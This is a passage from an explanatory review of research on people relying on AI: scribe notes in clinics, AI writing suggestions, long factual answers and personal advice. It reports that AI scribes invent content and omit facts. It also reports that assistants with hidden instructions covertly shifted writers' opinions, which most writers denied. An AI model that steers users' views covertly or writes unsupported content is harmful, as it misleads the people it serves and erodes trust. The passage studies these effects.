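| "Takes his tablets daily" | Ivan: "I stopped on Monday" | False statement |
| "Has a history of asthma" | Ivan: "My brother has asthma" | Wrong person |
| Nothing | Ivan: "I nearly fainted twice" | Omission |
| "Lungs clear" | Nobody mentions his lungs | Unsupported, but possibly true |
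| Nothing | Silence while Hannah feels an irregular pulse | Missing from both |

The recording settles the first two lines, whereas most sentences in a reply to a patient can't be settled this way. It doesn't settle the last two. Hannah may have listened to Ivan's lungs without commenting, in which case the scribe's statement is correct even though the scribe had no basis for it. Her finding about his pulse belongs in the note, but a researcher who had only the recording wouldn't know it was missing. The recording also can't show whether what Ivan said was true, since he may actually have stopped on Tuesday.

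### Why omissions are harder to catch than false statements

Hannah can find false statements by checking each line of the note, but to find omissions she has to go through the conversation and check whether each thing that came up is in the note. If the note has 20 statements and the conversation 200, that is ten times as many checks. Most of the 200 don't belong in a note, so she also has to decide whether each missing item matters.

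Her memory helps, but perhaps less than she thinks. The line about daily tablets may remind her that Ivan had said something different, but nothing in the draft reminds her of the fainting, which it leaves out. Highlights like those Sarti and colleagues tested don't help either, because software can't highlight words that aren't there. The software would need to list what it had left out, and a long list would take almost as long to read as the transcript.

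The same difference affects anyone who audits notes. An auditor can calculate two rates:

unsupported rate = statements in the note without support in the recording ÷ all statements in the note

omission rate = relevant facts in the recording that are missing from the note ÷ all relevant facts in the recording

Two auditors can count the statements in an AI-drafted note and mostly agree on the total. If 1 of 20 lacks support, the rate of unsupported statements is 5%. The omission rate is harder to agree on because it depends on which facts the auditor thinks are relevant. One auditor might list 22 relevant facts and find 4 of them missing, a rate of 18%. Another who is stricter about relevance might list only 16 and find 1 missing, a rate of 6%, even though neither misheard anything.

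Message drafts have the same problem, although there is no recording. Ivan explains in his message what he wants to know, but the message alone doesn't show that a good reply must ask whether he has fainted. Recognizing that takes medical judgment, and leaving out such a question can be the most dangerous fault in a draft.

### What trials of scribes have measured

Most of the results on AI scribes concern time and well-being. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a randomized trial of two scribes, DAX and Nabla. They improved clinicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire by 2.83 and 2.69 points, respectively, and DAX also reduced clinicians' task load. The same review cites pooled results in which scribes reduced documentation time by about 0.7 standard deviations. It also warns that the notes can contain invented content and omit information.

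Estimates of the time saved vary with the design of the study:

- A study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, which *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes, compared 1,809 who adopted scribes with colleagues who didn't. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.
- *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 73 seconds per visit in an emergency department, after adjusting for differences between patients. The study was not randomized.
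- In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers in simulated visits spent 36.3% of the visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. The whole visit got shorter too, but not significantly.

Without a comparison group, a study can greatly overstate how much time a scribe saves. In *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes (30 seconds) among 3,442 physicians who used a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes (18 seconds) among physicians in the same setting who didn't. The scribe can therefore account for only about 12 of the 30 seconds.

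Time saved is an ambiguous measure of whether clinicians rely appropriately on AI scribes. A scribe saves a clinician time because she types less, and it saves her even more if she signs the note without reading it. Both might improve her well-being, at least until an error causes trouble. To distinguish time saved on typing from time saved by skipping review, a trial would have to keep the draft, the signed note and the recording of each visit. Auditors could then count each type of error in the draft and in the signed note, and compare the counts with the clinician's edits.

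In a simulated visit where an actor plays the patient from a script, researchers know in advance which facts the patient will mention. They can agree on which of those facts belong in the note before anyone has seen a draft. The omission rate is then the share of the agreed facts that the draft leaves out.

### When clinicians edit less over time

If a hospital's clinicians change less and less of their drafts, the reason may be better drafts or weaker review, as with the agent code that developers keep. With invented numbers for 100 notes:

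| | Errors in drafts | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Sixth month, better drafts | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Sixth month, weaker review | 40 | 15 | 25 |

In both scenarios for the sixth month, clinicians make half as many corrections as before. In the first, they still catch three quarters of the errors, and the signed notes have improved. In the second, they catch 15 of 40 errors, and the signed notes contain more than twice as many errors as before.

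Both changes can also happen together. If the drafts contain 20 errors and clinicians correct only 10, the signed notes contain 10 errors, the same number as in the first month, although clinicians now miss half of the errors instead of a quarter. Whether missing a larger share is a problem depends on how they use the time they save.

Trends in the use of message drafts are just as hard to interpret. In the trial by Afshar and colleagues, use was 35.8% in the follow-up period, about double the overall rate. But 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians by then, so the increase may reflect the change in users. Better instructions to the model had reduced the number of thumbs-down ratings without changing how often clinicians used the drafts.

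Keeping the software unchanged for a few months would rule out model improvements as the reason for fewer corrections, but clinicians might still have learned to work with it. For example, Hannah might start saying "your pulse is irregular" aloud so that the scribe can record it, and her drafts would then need fewer corrections.

Researchers could plant errors here, as with coding agents, but a planted error in a real patient's note could do harm if Hannah missed it. Researchers would have to catch it before it entered the record, or use simulated visits. They don't need to plant false statements in notes, because auditors can find existing ones by listening to recordings from the first and sixth months. If Hannah corrects the same share of them in both months, her review has not weakened, however little she edits. To check for omissions, the auditors would first have to agree on which facts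 belonged in the note.

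## Writing with AI suggestions: how a draft shapes the final text

An AI tool can change what people write even when nothing in the text is wrong. Suppose Julia replies to an online post that asks whether social media is good for society. She types "Social media", and the tool suggests "helps families stay in touch" in grey text. She accepts it, changes "families" to "friends", and describes finding two old classmates online. Every sentence is true and she is happy to put her name to it, but without the suggestion she might have written about a drawback of social media instead, such as how badly her son sleeps.

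Anchoring is how far a draft or suggestion moves the final text toward itself, compared with what the person would have written alone. An experimenter can't measure anchoring in Julia's post by counting errors, because the post doesn't contain any.

### Why one document can't reveal influence

Copied words are an unreliable sign of influence. They overstate the suggestion's influence if Julia would have written "helps friends stay in touch" anyway, and understate it if the suggestion gave her the idea for the story about her classmates, which she typed herself. We can't know for certain without the post she would have written alone, and she never wrote one, just as the project manager never wrote her email alone.

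Researchers can still estimate the average effect by deciding at random who gets an assistant. Suppose 200 people answer the question, and 60 of the 100 with an assistant praise social media, compared with 40 of the 100 without one. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, so, chance aside, the assistant added 20 favorable posts, though nobody can tell which of the 60 they are. Comparing people who chose to use an assistant with people who didn't would not work, because the two groups may have disagreed about social media from the start.

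### Characters, word sequences and meaning

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, measure how much of the final text came from suggestions:

AI character share = characters in the final text that came from AI suggestions ÷ all characters in the final text

To allow for edits, a program looks for the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in the suggestion and the final text. Julia's opening, "Social media helps friends stay in touch.", has 41 characters, including spaces. If the program compares single characters, 24 of them (59%) match the suggestion. Four of those are the letters f, i, e and s, which "families" and "friends" happen to share.

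Character share can differ greatly from acceptance rate. In the group that used Gao's tool without any intervention, people accepted 8.7% of the suggestions, but 36.4% of the characters in their essays came from the AI. The tool fetched new suggestions as often as every half second, so people ignored most of them.

A second measure also works for chatbots, which have no log of accepted suggestions. Jo and Raghavan use it in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. A program searches the chatbot's replies for every run of *n* consecutive words in the final text. It ignores runs that the writer had already typed into the request, since the chatbot was only repeating them.

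adoption score = runs of *n* words that came from the AI ÷ all runs of *n* words

The score depends heavily on *n*, the number of words in each run. Suppose someone replaces every tenth word of a 100-word AI text. With *n* = 10, all 91 runs contain a replaced word, so the score is 0. With *n* = 3, 70 of the 98 runs are intact, so the score is 71%. Jo and Raghavan used runs of ten words for stories of 250 to 350 words and runs of three for product pitches of 100 to 125 words, because small edits to a short text could otherwise hide a lot of copying.

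Neither measure is good at detecting paraphrase. For that, researchers use embeddings, in which a model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists:

cosine similarity = (list A · list B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The highest possible value is 1, for lists that point in the same direction. Embeddings also pick up style to some extent. Different models give different scores, so Jo and Raghavan used seven models.

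### How much similarity arises without any influence

Texts on the same subject overlap even when neither influenced the other, so Green and colleagues also compared unaided translations with the machine's version. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, made the same comparison for essays.

The study's 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers then compared every answer, including those written without a suggestion, with the AI suggestion for that task.

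| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Writers who didn't see it | Writers who saw it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The first row is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. People who had something to borrow from scored 0.676 on similarity of meaning, compared with 0.642 for people who had nothing to borrow from. The difference of 0.034 could be due to chance, so the 0.676 score is not evidence of heavy borrowing. The clearest change was in tone, which a writer might not think of as something to copy.

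The baseline has to come from the same task, because unaided writers scored 0.670 on similarity of meaning for the analytical question and 0.615 for the creative one. These writers must also have had no outside help. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their original 54 participants for using outside tools, and cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use LLMs for writing tasks. Any tool users they missed would raise the baseline and make the suggestion seem less influential than it was.

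Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where the AI gave a complete answer. In the creative task it gave only bullet points, and only tone changed significantly. Complete answers may influence writers more than bullet points do, but the experiment can't show this because the kind of help changed along with the kind of task. Welzel and Vincent treat their results as exploratory because they tested several related measures on a small group.

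### Suggestions that change what writers think

Earlier experiments had found that predictive text affects what people write as well as how fast they type. In work by Arnold and colleagues, described in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people wrote more positive reviews with a tool that favored positive words and more negative ones with a tool that favored negative words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports that other research linked suggestions to shorter and more predictable texts.

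Jakesch and colleagues tested whether the suggestions would also change the writers' own opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on Julia's question, whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. A second got suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and a third from a version with hidden instructions to explain why it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence, and the writers later answered a survey about their views.

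Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to say in the survey that they held that opinion. The researchers deliberately made the assistants extreme and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. When a participant argued the other way, the software inserted another hidden instruction just before the last sentence to steer the suggestions back towards the assistant's opinion. The experiment shows that an assistant can shift opinions, but because of these design choices it probably exaggerates how much an ordinary one does.

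*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Those given AI suggestions favoring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Another group saw the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

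Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words. Their AI character share was 0, so by that measure they had not relied on the AI. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose whether to accept anything, and those who accepted nothing may already have differed from the control group.

The second experiment partly deals with that problem, because the researchers had recorded all 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not change. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and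 denied that the assistant had influenced them.

How this happens is still unclear. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in mind. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. This description fits even those who accepted no suggestions. Julia could reject "helps families stay in touch" and still spend the next minute thinking about families instead of sleep.

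### Writers who become more alike

If Julia's post resembles the AI's suggestion, it may also resemble the posts of everyone else who got a similar suggestion. Each post can be good on its own while the collection loses variety. No single document reveals this loss, so researchers compare each text with all the others written under the same conditions and average the similarities.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI suggestions make writing more alike by moving it toward one culture's style. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly assigned some in each country to get suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote a request to a boss for two weeks' leave.

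| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Indian writers | 24 | 36 |
| American writers | 29 | 29 |

The Indian and American participants who wrote without AI show how the two groups' essays differ without suggestions. With suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. This changed both the content of their essays, such as which foods they named, and the style, such as describing their own festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. The comparison among Indian participants includes only 60 people, 24 of whom wrote without AI, and uses only one model.

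Gao and colleagues reused these tasks with 149 new participants and again found that Indian writers kept more AI text than Americans did (44% of characters, compared with 18%). This supports one part of the explanation, but the experiment couldn't test whether suggestions shift style, because every participant received them.

People who can talk with a chatbot and edit its drafts recover some of the lost variety. Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write short stories and 400 people write pitches for a digital camera, half of them with a chatbot. The chatbot's first drafts were very alike, and many stories began with "I woke up". The texts that people submitted were more varied, but in 19 of 28 comparisons of embeddings they were still significantly more alike than texts by unaided writers. In the stories, the differences between aided and unaided texts had almost disappeared in wording but remained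 in style and narrative, so a measure based on copied words would not have detected them.

### Rewarding originality and describing the AI's values

This influence depends partly on the writer's goal. Jo and Raghavan promised half their participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among those writing pitches with the chatbot, the median adoption score was 0.67 with the originality bonus and 0.87 with the quality bonus. The pitches were also more varied with the originality bonus on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

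Even the writers who kept little of the chatbot's text in their stories asked it for help almost three times on average, often for a full draft, so the extra variety seems to have come mainly from their own editing. But texts written for the originality bonus scored slightly lower on technical quality. Whether someone who keeps 87% of a draft relies on it too much therefore depends partly on what the text is for. For example, a buyer may only want to know what a camera does, and gains little from an unusual description of its zoom.

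Gao and colleagues tried to change reliance without changing the reward. Before the writing tasks, they showed some participants a chart of the AI's "values", such as how important it rated family, work and religion. They made the chart by asking GPT-4o each of 15 questions from an international survey at least ten times.

| What participants did before writing | AI character share |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey themselves, saw no chart | 0.364 |
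| Saw the chart | 0.238 |
| Answered the survey themselves, then saw the chart | Not significantly lower |
| Answered the survey themselves, then saw their answers beside the AI's | Not significantly lower |

Seeing the chart alone reduced the AI's share by about a third. A direct comparison with the writers' own values had less effect, although the researchers had expected it to have more. The evidence for the main result is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test appears to treat the 158 essays as independent even though 79 people wrote two each. Rahman and colleagues found a more serious form of this problem with lines of code.

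The chart may have worked by making people more wary of the AI, or by reminding them to write about themselves. Spotting biased suggestions probably doesn't explain the effect, because most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values on the chart. This result doesn't contradict the failed warnings in the experiments on opinions, because Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people kept, not what they believed afterwards. People who keep no AI text can still change their minds.

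### When the writer approves of the result

One might object that none of this is overreliance if the writer endorses the final text. People have long taken ideas from editors, friends and books. Julia may be glad that the suggestion reminded her of her classmates. An assistant can also help people say what they already think.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main experiment, 1,501 people in the UK each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on each of three political proposals. For each paragraph, they then received an AI version based on their input, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes in only 23% of cases, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63%. In slightly more than half of the cases where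 they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort.

But writers can approve of a text as a whole without approving of everything the AI did to it. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. With AI, writers came across as more informative (by 23.4 points out of 100), clearer (9.5), more confident (7.8) and more extreme (4.5). The writers said they would welcome seeming clearer, but most did not want to seem more extreme.

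The writers may not have noticed the change, or they may have accepted it because the paragraph was clearer. To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited no more often, and preferred the AI version about as often as before. This suggests that writers accept the change in exchange for clarity, although a general warning doesn't show them which sentences have become too extreme.

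A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers had the model write several paragraphs and used software to pick the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the increase in extremeness by more than half, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident. A company that builds its assistant around what writers approve of would have little reason to use this method.

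A writer's approval of an AI-assisted text also doesn't make it a better guide for readers who use it to judge the writer. In a game with real money, people entrusted more to strangers who had written a paragraph with AI help than to those who had written unaided. The difference was 2.5 pence out of 20 where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and 0.6 pence where it had changed this little.

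The more basic reply is that the assistant may have changed what the writer endorses. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned participants an assistant that favored social media or one that opposed it, so the two groups held similar views on average beforehand. Afterwards, each group leaned towards its own assistant's opinion. Julia may be sincere when she says she agrees with her post, but with the other assistant she might have agreed just as sincerely with the opposite post. The same difficulty arises when people judge advice about their own lives by whether they are glad they took it.

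A change of mind can be reasonable, and Julia may have met a good argument that she had never considered. But good arguments don't seem to be the whole explanation, because a list of the same arguments moved opinions less than the autocomplete suggestions did. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people may have read the list less attentively.

Welzel and Vincent don't call all adoption of AI suggestions overreliance. They consider it a concern if writers don't know how much the AI has shaped their text, if adoption defeats the purpose of the task, or if the text misrepresents what they think. By that standard, AI influence on a request for two weeks' leave is mostly harmless, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes a similar point about banal emails. The opinion experiments meet the first condition because most participants denied an influence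 that the researchers measured.

The third condition is harder to test, because Julia's opinion may have changed while she was writing. Researchers could record her opinion beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, and ask again a month after she last used the assistant. The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. If groups whose assistants favored opposite views had converged again after a month, many of the posts would express opinions that their writers held only briefly.

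## Long factual answers that are partly right

When a chatbot answers a factual question, it usually gives reasons too. The answer may be right and the reasons wrong, or the reverse. Facts are easier to score than opinions because people can look them up. But a reader who gets the question right may still have accepted a false reason or rejected a true one.

### One answer, five claims

Suppose Karim asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and it says yes. The question and the wrong answer come from an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The answer contains five main claims:

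| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Brazil is the continent's largest and most populous country | True |
| 2. Brazil has over 213 million people | About right |
| 3. South America has around 430 million people | About right |
| 4. Brazilians are a large majority of South Americans | False (213 ÷ 430 is just under half) |
| 5. More than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil | False (two thirds would be 287 million) |

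Karim divides 213 by 430, sees that the conclusion is wrong and answers "no". Lena believes all five claims and answers "yes". Marco distrusts chatbots, ignores the whole answer and guesses "no".

If an experimenter records only the final answers, Karim and Marco look the same, because both rejected wrong advice. But Karim relied on the chatbot for both figures and used them to find its mistake, while Marco rejected three true claims and guessed well. Claim-by-claim scoring separates them with two rates:

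overreliance = false claims the reader accepted ÷ all false claims

underreliance = true claims the reader rejected ÷ all true claims

Karim scores 0 on both overreliance and underreliance. Lena scores 2 ÷ 2 on overreliance and 0 ÷ 3 on underreliance, so she was right to accept most of the support but wrong to accept the conclusion. Marco scores 0 ÷ 2 on overreliance and 3 ÷ 3 on underreliance.

A different chatbot might answer "no, because Brazil has only 90 million people". Anyone who believes that gets the question right but also picks up a false population figure.

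As with the manager's email, the scores depend on how the experimenter splits the text, since claim 1 could count as one claim or two. The scores also weight every claim equally, although an error in the final step does more damage here than an error of a few million in the population.

### Finding out which claims a reader accepted

Karim's "no" doesn't show what he thinks of the other four claims. One way to find out is to have people judge each part. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 233 people checked composite statements with an AI's help. One statement said that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The statement is true only if all three parts are.

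Going through the parts did not improve people's decisions overall. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it also made some people too reluctant to follow good advice. Also asking people to consider how useful each supporting document was made the results worse, probably because the task became too demanding.

Another way to measure overreliance is to plant misinformation and see how far it influences what people write, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) did with participants' final submissions. Researchers can also ask readers to mark what they doubt. In *U-Lens* (2026), people highlighted suspicious passages in biographies and explanations while thinking aloud. Highlights are good evidence of doubt, but readers may have skimmed the passages they left unmarked, so a missing highlight is only weak evidence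 of belief.

Software can also show the evidence for each claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested this for answers to questions about research papers. People trusted the model less when they saw claims matched with evidence, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

How well people vet AI answers seems to depend on the kind of evidence they are given. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted AI answers with known errors, using either the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With retrieved passages, they did about as well as with the full document and worked faster. Explanations also made them fast, but people relied on the explanations too much and became less accurate. There was some evidence that long answers made this worse.

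### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They recruited 308 adults in the United States and gave each of them eight factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw one response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. They could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

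The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. When people saw both explanations and links, which many chatbots now provide, they accepted wrong answers 76.9% of the time, almost as often as when they saw the answer alone (78.2%).

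These figures don't show how many people Theta misled. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so many participants would have given the wrong answer anyway. Participants' answers weren't recorded before they saw Theta's response, so Schemmer's two rates can't be calculated.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. Participants still agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions seem to have helped some participants reject wrong answers, but the researchers did not add or remove contradictions, so part of the gap may come from the three questions themselves.

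Explanations don't always have this effect. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer multiple-choice questions and then revise their answers after seeing advice. Adding a written justification to the advice did not significantly change how much weight they gave it.

### Physicians who judged the citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record first answers. In their study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians used CORA, an AI system that bases its answers on passages it retrieves from clinical guidelines and a textbook.

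Each physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from having a second look. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had copied it every time, though they would also have accepted all its mistakes.

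The physicians resisted 64.6% of the AI's mistakes when their own first answer was right, and adopted its right answer 64.3% of the time when their own was wrong. These are Schemmer's two rates, and they vary sharply with what the physician thought of the citations.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
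| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

CORA's answers came with citations in both columns, so the bottom row does not show the effect of adding one. The columns differ in the physician's own opinion of the citations, given after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already starting to agree with that answer might have been more likely both to rate a passage as supportive and to switch. The row also contains only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are imprecise and that they did not vary the support experimentally.

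The top row includes right conclusions without convincing support. In 33 of the 50 decisions in the first column, the physician kept a wrong answer although CORA had the right one. Scored against an answer key, these decisions count as underreliance, but doubt was reasonable because CORA was right on only 65.8% of the questions where most raters saw no supporting passage, compared with 92.9% where they saw one.

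### Why sources helped in one experiment and misled in the other

The two results look contradictory because they come from different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without links, while Chanda and colleagues compared citations that physicians found convincing with citations they didn't. Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer resisted it 92% of the time, which fits the idea that sources help readers who notice a mismatch between the source and the answer.

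The two groups also used the sources differently. Of the 308 people who saw Theta's links, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole gap. The physicians had the passages on the screen and had to rate each one, so their mistakes can't have come from failing to open the sources.

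The content of the sources is probably more important. Theta's links led to real, mostly accurate web pages, where a reader could find the population of Brazil even if the chatbot had got it wrong. CORA cited the passages it had used to reach its answer. Such a passage can describe the right disease without showing that the answer is correct, and a reader who sees only the passage has nothing to contradict a wrong answer.

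The tasks and participants differed too. Checking a population figure takes less judgment than applying a passage about a skin disease to a particular patient. The physicians got 71% of the questions right alone. Their expertise could make them better at resisting bad advice than people answering trivia, but it may also have helped them see how a passage could fit the wrong answer, though neither experiment tested this second effect.

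Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing both right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that contradicts them, evidence that is only on the same topic, or no evidence. If researchers also randomly assigned people to see either links or excerpts, they could separate the effect of a source's content from the effect of the effort needed to open it.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

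Everyone in both experiments had to choose an answer. Outside an experiment, Karim could say he doesn't know how many people live in Brazil. ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026) reports that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, lowered accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), the paper behind the report, describes five experiments with 3,132 participants. The first of its three headline results comes from the second experiment, the accuracy figures pool several experiments, and the confidence figures come from the third experiment.

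All five experiments used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions. They also chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered these questions incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the other four, the software showed one of three answers the model had given earlier.

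| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Second: prepared answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| Third: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| Fourth: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth: advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

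When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the fourth experiment, participants with AI got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, and declined to answer 8%. That works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI. The incentives made participants ask for advice less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3) and improved their accuracy when AI was available, but they still rarely declined to answer.

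Accuracy dropped mostly because of how the researchers chose the questions and the model. Several newer models all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often got the others right. Accuracy might have risen if the researchers had used one of those models.

The loss of "I don't know" is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in every experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things has a reason to answer when one offers a suggestion, even if this one is wrong. A stronger test would give one group mostly correct advice and another mostly wrong advice, and let both find out how reliable it is. If "I don't know" disappeared equally in both groups, people would be ignoring what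 they had learned. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the effect with mostly correct advice.

### An answer key for the conclusion only

Like the older research, each of these experiments relied on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues based their questions on two children's fact books, Chanda and colleagues used medical exam questions, and Marcoccia and colleagues could check the films. None of the experiments scored every supporting claim. Kim's team looked for contradictions between the statements in each explanation, but this method can miss false statements that are consistent with each other.

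One of Kim's questions is whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts, and the answer in the key is "yes." The explanation for that answer relies on the number of light-sensitive cells in the retina, but includes the caveat that each component may not really be a moving part. A participant who notices this and answers "no" is recorded as having rejected correct advice, even though her objection to the explanation is sound.

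## Advice on personal and moral decisions

When people ask for advice about their own lives, even the conclusion may have no correct answer to check it against. Suppose Nora asks a chatbot whether she should leave Oscar, her partner of six years. She wants children, he says he doesn't, and he has just lost his job. Her question contains several smaller ones.

| Part of the question | What could settle it |
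|---|---|
| Can Nora afford the rent alone? | Her salary and the lease |
| Does Oscar mean it when he says he never wants children? | Oscar may know |
| Will she be happier in two years if she leaves? | Time, but only for the choice she makes |
| Does she want children more than she wants to stay with him? | What she values |
| Would it be wrong to leave him while he is out of work? | A moral judgment |

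An experimenter could measure Nora's reliance on the rent calculation in the same way as reliance on an answer about the population of Brazil. Oscar's intentions are also a matter of fact, but the chatbot has heard only Nora's side. She can only partly check the prediction about her happiness, because she will never see how the other choice would have gone. Even if she knew everything about rents and Oscar, she might still not know how much she wants children or what she owes him.

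A chatbot's answer usually mixes these parts. "Oscar is manipulative" both describes what he does and condemns it, and "you should leave" depends on every row of the table. When someone is deciding whether to leave a job, the notice period is a fact, but whether interesting work is worth more than secure work depends on the person.

### How many people follow personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 adults in the UK. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. Each then had a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. Eight versions discussed the participant's problem and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete advice, or included the participant's personal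 details. The ninth discussed the participant's hobbies, as a comparison.

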